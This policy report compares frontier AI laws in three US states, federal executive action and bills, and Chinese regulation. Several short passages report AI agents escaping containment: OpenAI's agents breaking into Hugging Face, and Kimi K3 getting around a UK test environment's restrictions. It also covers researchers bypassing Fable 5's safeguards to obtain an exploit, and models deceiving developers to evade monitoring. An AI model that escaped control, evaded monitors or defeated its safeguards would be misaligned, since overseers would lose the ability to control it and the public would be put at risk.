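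California has the strongest protection for whistleblowers. California and Illinois both forbid retaliation against employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. These protections cover only employees whose work deals with the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on an unrelated team must rely on general employment law. In California, employees can sue and recover legal fees. Once the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

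The penalties are small in all three states. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year, and a much smaller share for the leading developers.

### Whether one developer can comply with all three

Levi and colleagues see the Illinois law as part of an emerging patchwork of state rules, but the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the three laws as an apparently coordinated set. California's law provides for transparency, New York's for an oversight office and Illinois's for the audit. The paper predicts that many developers will follow the strictest common standard everywhere.

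The statutes mostly support the second view. A developer that writes one detailed framework, reports incidents within 72 hours and commissions an annual audit would meet most requirements in all three states, but would still have to file separately with each. New York could later use its rulemaking power to widen the differences.

New York's move towards California's text is also harmonisation in the strict sense, and it took only a few months. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *The new frontier*, call it a "Sacramento Effect" because New York's bill originally differed markedly from California's in its definitions, duties and penalties.

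The laws also allow for future federal rules. California and New York may let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule if it is substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. Illinois would accept compliance with suitable federal rules in place of compliance with its whole Act, but only if those rules also required independent audits. The Act calls this "interoperability", but it is closer to recognition, which means accepting compliance with another government's rules in place of one's own. None of the three clauses covers foreign law, so a developer could not follow the EU's Code of Practice instead of the state rules.

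### What legislators dropped on the way

The laws are milder than the bills that preceded them. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to have a way to shut a model down before they began training it. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He then convened a group of experts, which published its recommendations in June 2025. SB 53 was meant to carry out those recommendations, and an analysis for the California State Assembly described it as "much narrower than its predecessor". SB 53 still selects models by their training compute, as SB 1047 did. The larger change was in developers' duties, which moved from controlling models to publishing information about them.

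SB 53 lost provisions in its last weeks as a bill. The August 2025 version still required developers to keep audit reports for five years, according to Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025). The final law does not require audits. Large developers must describe their approach to using outside evaluators and disclose how far those evaluators took part, so a company could apparently comply by reporting that none did. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

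New York's legislators removed compulsory outside checks from an early draft, and negotiations with the governor cut the bill further. The version legislators passed included annual safety reviews and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The final maximums are $1 million and $3 million. The passed version would also have given the attorney general access to each developer's unredacted safety protocol, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final law lets the new office decide whether developers must send it their frameworks. It also omits the earlier ban on releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

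Among the state bills it compared, CSIS found that the strictest failed and modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. The Illinois audit requirement goes beyond that practice, but Capitol News Illinois (2026) reported that Anthropic backed the bill and sent representatives to the signing.

### What the laws have produced so far

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and there is little public evidence of its effects. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before the law took effect and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. This separation is a disadvantage for outsiders, because a company can put its legally binding promises in one document and its more ambitious ones in another that it may change at will.

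The quality of the frameworks varies widely. In July 2026 the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, a report card from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, gave Anthropic's framework a B–, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C– and xAI's a D. These grades do not measure legal compliance. Critics worry that a developer can cover the ten topics thinly and still comply.

Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) makes a broader version of this criticism. It scored SB 53 against ten principles of AI governance and found only partial or vague alignment, because the law requires developers to disclose what they intend to do but does not provide for verifying that they comply. The point about verification is stronger than the low score itself, since a transparency law was bound to score poorly on a test that looks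 for demonstrated safety. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

The California legislature answered part of this criticism in the law's findings. It noted that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. It said the law aimed to increase transparency, and accepted that safety would also depend on developers taking due care. On this view, even a framework that lacks detail is useful, because customers, journalists and legislators can compare it with better ones. Such comparisons can reveal weaknesses in what a company publishes, but not whether it quietly ignores a good framework. The Illinois audit is more likely to uncover that.

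The incident-reporting rules are even harder to judge from outside, because California exempts the reports from its public records law and its Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish anonymised totals until 2027. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how California is implementing SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that the state's choices will affect AI governance well beyond its borders.

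After OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August 2026 and served a subpoena on the company at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued in mid-November. The department's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

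The suit also calls OpenAI a "public nuisance", according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance claims long predate SB 53, whose duties add to those under other laws, so the case does not test the new statute alone. The nuisance claim may also give the state broader remedies, because a court can order a company to stop or repair a public nuisance, whereas SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines of up to $1 million per violation.

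## What has the US federal government done, and will it override the states?

The US federal government has not overridden the states' frontier AI laws so far. Congress has passed no law on frontier developers, and an executive order against state AI laws did not stop New York and Illinois from completing theirs. The administration has moved faster on the models themselves. In June 2026 it announced voluntary testing led by the National Security Agency (NSA), and ten days later it forced a leading model off the market.

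### The December 2025 order against state laws

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of 50 different state regimes. An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state law, so this one can affect state laws only indirectly.

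The Attorney General had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force could argue, for example, that a state law unconstitutionally regulates commerce in other states. That argument has been harder to win since 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California animal welfare law that mostly affected pork producers elsewhere.

A free speech argument may be more promising. The order told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws within 90 days, including any that force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. California's frontier law mostly requires disclosure. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that part of another California law, which made social media companies report on how they moderate content, probably violated the First Amendment.

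The order also makes states with onerous AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme and requires agencies to consider attaching similar conditions to other grants. A state that already had such a law could keep its grant by agreeing not to enforce the law while receiving the money. Lawyers at Latham & Watkins expected these measures to face legal hurdles and considered their full effect uncertain (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2025, *AI Executive Order Targets State Laws and Seeks Uniform Federal Standards*).

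The part most relevant to frontier developers may be an instruction to the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. Such a standard could displace the state transparency laws without a vote in Congress. But the commission regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, and would have to persuade the courts that its authority extends to AI models.

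Finally, the president's advisers had to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws. The draft had to spare state laws on child safety, data centres and state governments' own use of AI. The order does not list frontier safety as an exception.

California's law still took effect as planned three weeks later, and New York and Illinois went on to finish theirs.

### Testing agreements and the June 2026 order

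While challenging state rules, the administration continued a testing programme it had inherited. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, made voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test their models before and after release. By June 2026, according to *We hope to sign the agreement soon* (Hale, 2026), OpenAI, Google and others were submitting their latest models for review, and the White House was publicly urging Meta to do the same.

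Anthropic's Mythos model made officials more worried about AI-assisted hacking. The White House planned to sign an order on the subject in late May and invited the heads of AI companies, but abruptly postponed the signing, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer shared it with others, though some industry officials wanted 14 days. The version Trump signed on 2 June set the limit at 30 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

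The signed text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up a procedure with several steps:

1. The agencies develop classified benchmarks that measure how well a model can carry out cyber operations.
2. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies while the model is still in development.
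3. The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The aim is to let organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure find and repair weaknesses early.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so a public launch could come later still. The order covers only cyber capabilities. It would not cover a model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was poor at hacking, although the state laws and the EU's Code of Practice would require the developer to consider that risk.

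The order does not specify what happens if the tests go badly. Its section on frontier models creates no licensing requirement and no power to stop a release, but the government soon found a power to stop releases elsewhere.

### How export controls took Fable 5 off the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was available to everyone and came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests.

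Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. After the government learned of their report, Anthropic received a letter at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the national security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

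The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. These controls normally apply to shipments of sensitive goods and technology. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company needs a licence, effective immediately, to export a certain item. The rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States, other than a lawful permanent resident, as an export to that person's home country.

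It is disputed whether any of this applies to a chatbot. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that a user who prompts the model never sees its weights, architecture or source code. The Commerce Department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and using Fable 5 looks similar. The department could reply that foreign developers can extract a model's abilities through distillation. But the rules on deemed exports exclude the machine-readable version of a program, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. By that logic, access to a model would not become an export just because the model can be distilled.

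The letter also relied on a provision about military-intelligence uses by a few countries, including Russia and China, yet it applied to citizens of every country. Lawfare, a national security law website, was more favourable to the government, finding the legal basis at least plausible on its face. A legal technology company sued on 23 June, but the government withdrew the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide whether they were lawful.

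The technical case for the order is also hard to assess, because the government has not published its evidence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the exploit. If that is right, cutting off foreign users did little to keep this ability from them. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it named the models it compared, so its claim is easier to check than the government's.

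### What the shutdown meant abroad and how it ended

Users outside the United States lost the models overnight, without notice and with no way to appeal to their own governments. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had lost access to Fable 5. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Nolan (2026) reported these reactions in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* and noted that Europe's only frontier developer is Mistral, whose models lag behind the American ones. A European Commission spokesperson said that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

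Many companies with international staff had built Anthropic's models into their own software, often so that it switched automatically to the newest model. Greenberg Traurig advised them to find every tool that could send a request to Fable 5 and to check which foreign employees could use the model, even indirectly. A US company could therefore risk breaking the export rules if a foreign engineer in its own office used such a tool. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argued that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as serial-numbered goods that inspectors can track.

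Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extremely strong. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

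Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed, as part of the settlement, to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and computing power for tests.

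Anthropic objected to the procedure. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts. It warned that if every narrow flaw in a model's safeguards justified a recall, no developer could release a new frontier model.

### A voluntary framework that nobody can read

The government also used its influence less formally that month. OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request and delayed the public launch. Chief executive Sam Altman said this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal". By the end of June, officials had withdrawn one frontier model and held back another, although the testing framework Trump had ordered did not yet exist.

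Officials finished the framework by the deadline at the start of August. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, according to The Next Web. The order required the benchmarks and the capability threshold to be secret but did not classify the framework itself, and observers had expected to see it. The White House decided not to publish it (Axios, 2026, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*).

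On 4 August officials presented the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to it. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) pointed out that the White House had announced no agreements. Both accounts can be true, since companies can accept a plan in a meeting without signing anything.

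Smaller companies were at a disadvantage from the start. *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (Semafor, 2026) reported that people in the industry worried firms without a briefing would not volunteer because they knew too little about what they were joining. Officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). By September, a coalition of groups from the left and the right was calling for the framework to be published. It was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had access to the document or whether it stopped developers from sharing their models with foreign governments.

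Critics from different political camps say the result is effectively a licensing system. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the centre-right Foundation for American Innovation, made this argument in June, citing Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive Center for American Progress, reached the same view after August and described the framework as "voluntary" in name only. The critics are right that developers have an incentive to take the tests. A developer can legally decline, but it knows that the Commerce Department can stop its model with a letter. However, the system lacks much of what makes licensing tolerable for companies, such as published criteria, a deadline for a decision and a right of appeal.

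### What the bills in Congress would do

Congress could replace this improvised system with a statute, but it has struggled to agree on one, largely because most proposals would also override state laws. In 2025 Republicans tried to use a budget bill to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, without any federal rules to replace them. They later offered a five-year version as a compromise, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

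The next serious attempt to override the states offered federal rules in return. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It follows the state laws closely, with the same 10^26 threshold, published safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports, but differs in some details. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft does not require a catastrophe to come from a single incident, so many smaller harms could count together. Developers would also have to report the theft of a model's weights even if no one had been injured. But they would not have to report that a model had deceived them to evade monitoring, which the state laws require in some cases.

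Its main addition is a system of licensed auditors. Each large developer would have to hire an independent verification organisation within a year of enactment and every six months after that. The auditor would check whether the developer had complied with the law and whether its safeguards were adequate, which is a harder question than Illinois's auditors must answer. CAISI would license the auditors and could order extra audits after an incident. It would leave the standards institute that now houses it and become a separate regulator with $100 million a year.

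However, auditors could only report their findings. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI argues in *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) that the draft leaves unclear what happens if an auditor finds a developer's safeguards inadequate. CAISI could penalise a company for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records, and federal and state attorneys general could ask a court for an injunction against violations. But neither power clearly lets the government stop a company from releasing a dangerous model if it has filed all its paperwork.

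By September, Senate negotiators were considering much stronger powers. Majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were discussing a "duty of care" that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government would be able to block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises the talks, which Reuters first reported. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have, and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts.

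Anthropic circulated its own bill in Congress, and Politico published the confidential text on 16 October. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than proposals already before Congress. Anthropic said the part on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

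| Proposal | Who checks the model or developer | Can the government block a model? | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | Private auditors licensed by CAISI | No clear power, though courts could stop violations | Ceiling on rules for model development, for three years |
| Senate talks | In dispute | Yes, and the company could then go to court | Override, with details unsettled |
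| Anthropic's leaked bill | Evaluators who need no licence | Only if a court finds an imminent catastrophic risk | Override of some laws |

Under the Senate proposal, a model would presumably stay off the market while the company sued, whereas Anthropic's bill would let it stay on sale until the government had proved its case in court. That difference could decide a case like Fable 5, where the government acted within three days of the launch and the dispute ended in less than three weeks.

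Congress has other proposals. The FRONTIER Act has a bill number, H.R. 9925, and Trahan proposed revisions on 19 November. The SAFE AI Act is still an outline.

### Should federal law be a ceiling or a floor?

Federal law can set a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which does not. The White House wants a ceiling. In its December 2025 order, it argues that 50 separate sets of rules make compliance harder, especially for start-ups, and that some states in effect regulate companies beyond their borders. It also argues that laws such as Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination may force models to give false answers.

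These arguments are stronger against state AI laws in general than against the three frontier laws, which are nearly uniform, exempt almost every start-up from their heaviest duties and don't regulate bias. The argument about state borders is stronger. A developer will not train a separate model for each state, so California's legislature partly decides how companies behave in states whose voters did not elect it.

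Bullock argues for federal rules for a different reason, which is that the federal government has more technical capacity than the states. Illinois requires audits but gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for those audits, and the developer pays the auditor. Bullock expects that without minimum standards, auditors will compete for business by being lenient. The Commerce Department could write such standards, and no state agency can match its experience of running complex technical programmes. It could also demand better safety frameworks than the thin document that xAI published to comply with California's law.

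Yet Bullock opposes the Great American AI Act as written because of its preemption clause, which would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. States could still apply general laws and regulate what happens after deployment. Bullock would consider the exchange reasonable if the clause displaced only the three frontier laws, and he thinks most AI safety advocates would support it or stay neutral. But he doubts that courts would read the clause so narrowly. No earlier preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so judges would have no precedent to follow.

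The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that a state law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably survive the federal draft, but a law requiring companies to train or test chatbots differently before release might not, even if both were meant to protect children. That uncertainty helps explain why child safety groups oppose the draft, although it is mainly about catastrophic risk.

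A ceiling would also make the states depend on how well federal officials do their job. Bullock notes that Lutnick, whose department would write the rules, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. If the department did little, the states could not make up for it with their own rules until the three years ended. A floor would let them do so, but developers might then face different rules again, and Republicans would lose their main reason to vote for the bill.

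The state laws already offer a narrower solution through clauses that accept suitable federal rules in place of their own. The audits in the Great American AI Act draft would help it qualify in Illinois, but its 15-day deadline for incident reports may be too long for New York, which requires them within 72 hours. A federal law with strict enough requirements could therefore replace much of the states' system without a preemption clause.

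### What changes in January 2027

Democrats take control of Congress when the new members' terms begin on 3 January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Cruz will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee, and Thune will lose control of the Senate's agenda. This makes Congress much less likely to pass a law that overrides the states and adds few safety duties.

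A strong federal law may not follow. Trump can veto any bill until his term ends in January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, so they will need Republican support. Trahan has shown that a Democrat may accept preemption in return for federal safety rules, and the 99 to 1 vote showed that Republicans will not always support preemption that gives the states nothing in return. Any deal will probably have to combine real federal duties with a limited override of state law.

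Democratic committee chairs will not need the president's signature to hold hearings on the Fable 5 order or subpoena the unpublished testing framework, although the White House may resist. They cannot stop the Commerce Department from sending another export control letter unless Congress passes a law. Meanwhile, New York's law and the first parts of Illinois's take effect on 1 January, two days before the new Congress begins.

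## What does China require?

China has regulated public chatbots since August 2023, two years before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. It still has no national AI law, according to a November report by the Chinese business news outlet Caixin, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Instead, government departments issue regulations on particular kinds of online service, and technical standards fill in the detail. The main regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), also polices what people publish online, which helps explain what it looks for in a chatbot.

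The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other government bodies issued in July 2023. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. A service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, as a general-purpose chatbot can, must also pass a security assessment and file with the CAC.

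### Before a chatbot can launch

The developer first assesses the service itself or hires an outside body to do so. It then applies to the CAC's provincial office with the assessment report, a description of the training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Provincial officials check the application and can try out the model before they pass it to the national office. A company that builds an app on a model someone else has already filed usually only has to register the app with the province.

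"Filing" is legally a form of notification, but it works much like a licence because companies wait for the CAC to accept the filing before they open the service. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until the end of August, after it had official approval. Developers in the EU and the three US states decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to release, while in China the CAC makes the final decision, at least on how the model answers the public.

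### What the tests measure

Developers prepare for filing with the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek were among the organisations that drafted it. The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

- content that violates "socialist core values", which ranges from inciting people to overthrow the state to promoting terrorism or pornography
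- discrimination
- commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets
- harm to other people's rights, including their privacy and reputation
- inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical information

The developer builds three banks of test questions and updates them at least once a month.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample for a manual test | Pass mark |
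|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The last question bank stops developers from passing by making the model refuse anything sensitive. It has to cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender and health. The model has to give acceptable answers to these questions, so a chatbot that avoided every question about Chinese history would fail.

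These pass marks would make little sense for catastrophic risks. A model can pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000. A regulator might tolerate that rate for biased remarks, but even one complete set of instructions for making a pathogen could be too many. The standard's 31 risks do not explicitly include a model's ability to help build weapons, break into computer networks or evade human control. Some of these dangers might fall under "endangering national security", but the standard does not require developers to measure them.

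The standard also regulates training data. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website, the developer must check a sample and reject the source if more than 5% of it is illegal or "unhealthy". It must check again after collection and then filter everything it plans to use. It must also keep a keyword library of at least 10,000 terms and update it weekly. Security requirements include searching the model for backdoors, hidden triggers that change its behaviour. The developer must repeat its own assessment after an important update.

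The State Administration for Market Regulation classes the standard as "recommended", so breaking it is not in itself an offence. But according to its introduction, the standard supports filing and testing, and a developer that ignored it would probably struggle to get a filing accepted. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* similarly describes an earlier draft as a supporting document for the Interim Measures. How closely companies follow the standard after launch is less certain. CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* finds it unclear how far they will follow such guidelines while they rush to develop new models.

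### Labels on AI-generated content

Separate rules on labelling have applied since 1 September 2025. Developers must add a visible or audible label to content that could mislead the public, such as a realistic video or a synthetic voice. They must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata that identifies the company whose service produced it. Social media platforms must check for the hidden label and tell users when a post is, or may be, AI-generated. A user can ask for a file without the visible label but then becomes responsible for labelling it. The developer must keep a record of the request for at least six months.

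The technical standard behind these labelling rules is compulsory, unlike the one on chatbot tests. A label can help someone recognise a deepfake or help the police trace it, but it doesn't make a dangerous model safer.

### What these rules leave out

None of these duties depends on training compute. Even a small model must go through the tests if it runs a public chatbot. The Interim Measures exclude companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public, so a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP does not have to be tested if its developer uses it only in-house. A Chinese developer whose agents escaped during an internal test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, would not have had to file the model beforehand. The three US state laws do require large developers to report on internal use.

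This system also does not suit open-weight models well, which anyone can download. The national standard defines a service provider as someone who offers generative AI through an interactive or programming interface. Publishing weights provides neither, so on that definition the release alone would not require a filing. A company that downloads the weights and runs a public chatbot on them would have to file. Leading Chinese developers usually offer a chatbot as well, so some version of the model does go through the tests. The tests cover the model's raw answers, before any outside filter removes the bad ones. But someone who downloads the weights can retrain the model to answer questions it was trained to refuse.

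This gap matters more as Chinese models improve. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a UK AI Security Institute test environment, according to the Reuters report *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (AsiaOne, 2026). A model could pass every test in the national standard and still be able to get around such restrictions.

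### Frontier risk in the AI Safety Governance Framework

Chinese officials have discussed such risks mainly in a different document, the AI Safety Governance Framework. Two bodies under the CAC publish it: TC260, the committee that writes many of China's AI standards, and the national computer emergency response centre. The first version, published in September 2024, said nobody could rule out that a future AI would acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. Version 2.0, published in September 2025, added a governance principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control", and the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence.

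*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, a Carnegie Endowment analysis (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), found that version 2.0 also went further on weapons. Version 2.0 warns that extremists could use AI to gain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and recommends keeping sensitive material on them out of the training data. To guard against loss of control, it calls for humans to keep the final decision at critical stages, and for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" in extreme situations.

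The framework's advice on open-weight models is thinner. It recognises that a defect in one model can spread to every product built on it, and that criminals can turn an open model into a malicious one. Its only remedy, which Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying, is that developers should do more to assess how flaws spread.

The framework also introduces a method for grading risk by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. Ten days after the framework was published, TC260 invited organisations to help turn the method into a formal standard. Grading by intelligence could eventually bring China closer to the EU and the US states, because a model's duties would depend partly on its abilities. The method is still general, and regulators in each sector would have to adapt it.

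### Which of these texts bind developers?

Version 2.0 is non-binding guidance. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, is binding, but its new article on AI mostly commits the government to support AI research and computing infrastructure, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article doesn't specify which dangerous abilities developers should test for. The law's general security duties apply to AI companies as they do to other network operators.

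In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed safety commitments through an industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them before release, protect their data and infrastructure, and be more open about their safety measures. Unlike the Seoul commitments, which Zhipu had signed earlier that year, these don't include setting a level of risk at which a company would stop. There is no legal penalty for breaking them.

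In May 2026 the CAC and other regulators issued guidelines on AI agents. According to Reuters, the guidelines call on developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. They list "operational loss of control" as a security risk and say that users should keep the final say over agents' decisions. The guidelines come closer than any of the other documents to applying the idea of human control to products already in use.

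| Text | Status | What it does about frontier risk |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures (2023) | Binding | Requires assessment and filing of public services, mainly for content |
| Labelling rules (2025) | Binding | Nothing directly |
| Standard on chatbot tests (2025) | Recommended, but supports filing | Tests content, with some security requirements |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law (2026) | Binding | Commits the state to more monitoring and supervision |
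| Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) | Guidance | Covers weapons, open models and loss of control |
| Company commitments (2024) | Voluntary | Promise testing and safety teams, without risk thresholds |
| Guidelines on agents (2026) | Guidance from regulators | Address loss of control while agents are running |

### Plans for an AI law

On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said the government would speed up "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation. Wang also promised laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, as well as safety standards and ethical rules covering AI's whole life cycle, Caixin reported.

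The reference to the life cycle could matter for frontier models because standards that covered training and internal testing would, unlike the filing system, apply before a developer offered a model to anyone. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European standards project in China, notes that the framework already makes technical recommendations for each stage of the life cycle, which TC260 could build on.

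The government had made similar promises before. China's justice minister said at the annual parliamentary session in March that work on AI legislation would move faster this year, and TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* reported that a planning agency spokesman said the same about the AI law in July. Wang gave no date for a draft or a vote, and did not say whether the law would single out frontier models.

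According to Yicai's *国家发改委：强化对人工智能就业替代风险监测预警* (2026), Wang also spoke that day about job losses, deepfakes, privacy, the protection of children and old people, and emotional dependence on chatbots. A comprehensive law would have to cover all of these, so frontier safety might get only a few articles.

Yet Wang did connect the year's AI safety incidents to the need for common rules. Sina Finance's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026) reported that Wang called for countries to develop safety standards together and coordinate warnings about vulnerabilities. Wang added that a Chinese model had recently helped respond to an international security incident. The model was probably Z.AI's GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used to analyse the break-in by OpenAI's agents. China has already led work on 78 international AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards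 on AI* (2026).

### The *Qiushi* essay

Two weeks after Wang spoke, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a much starker warning. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. In an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect, which might even threaten human survival, Qing Yuan wrote. Eleven days later, the journal's website repeated the passage almost unchanged in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (Qiushi, 2026).

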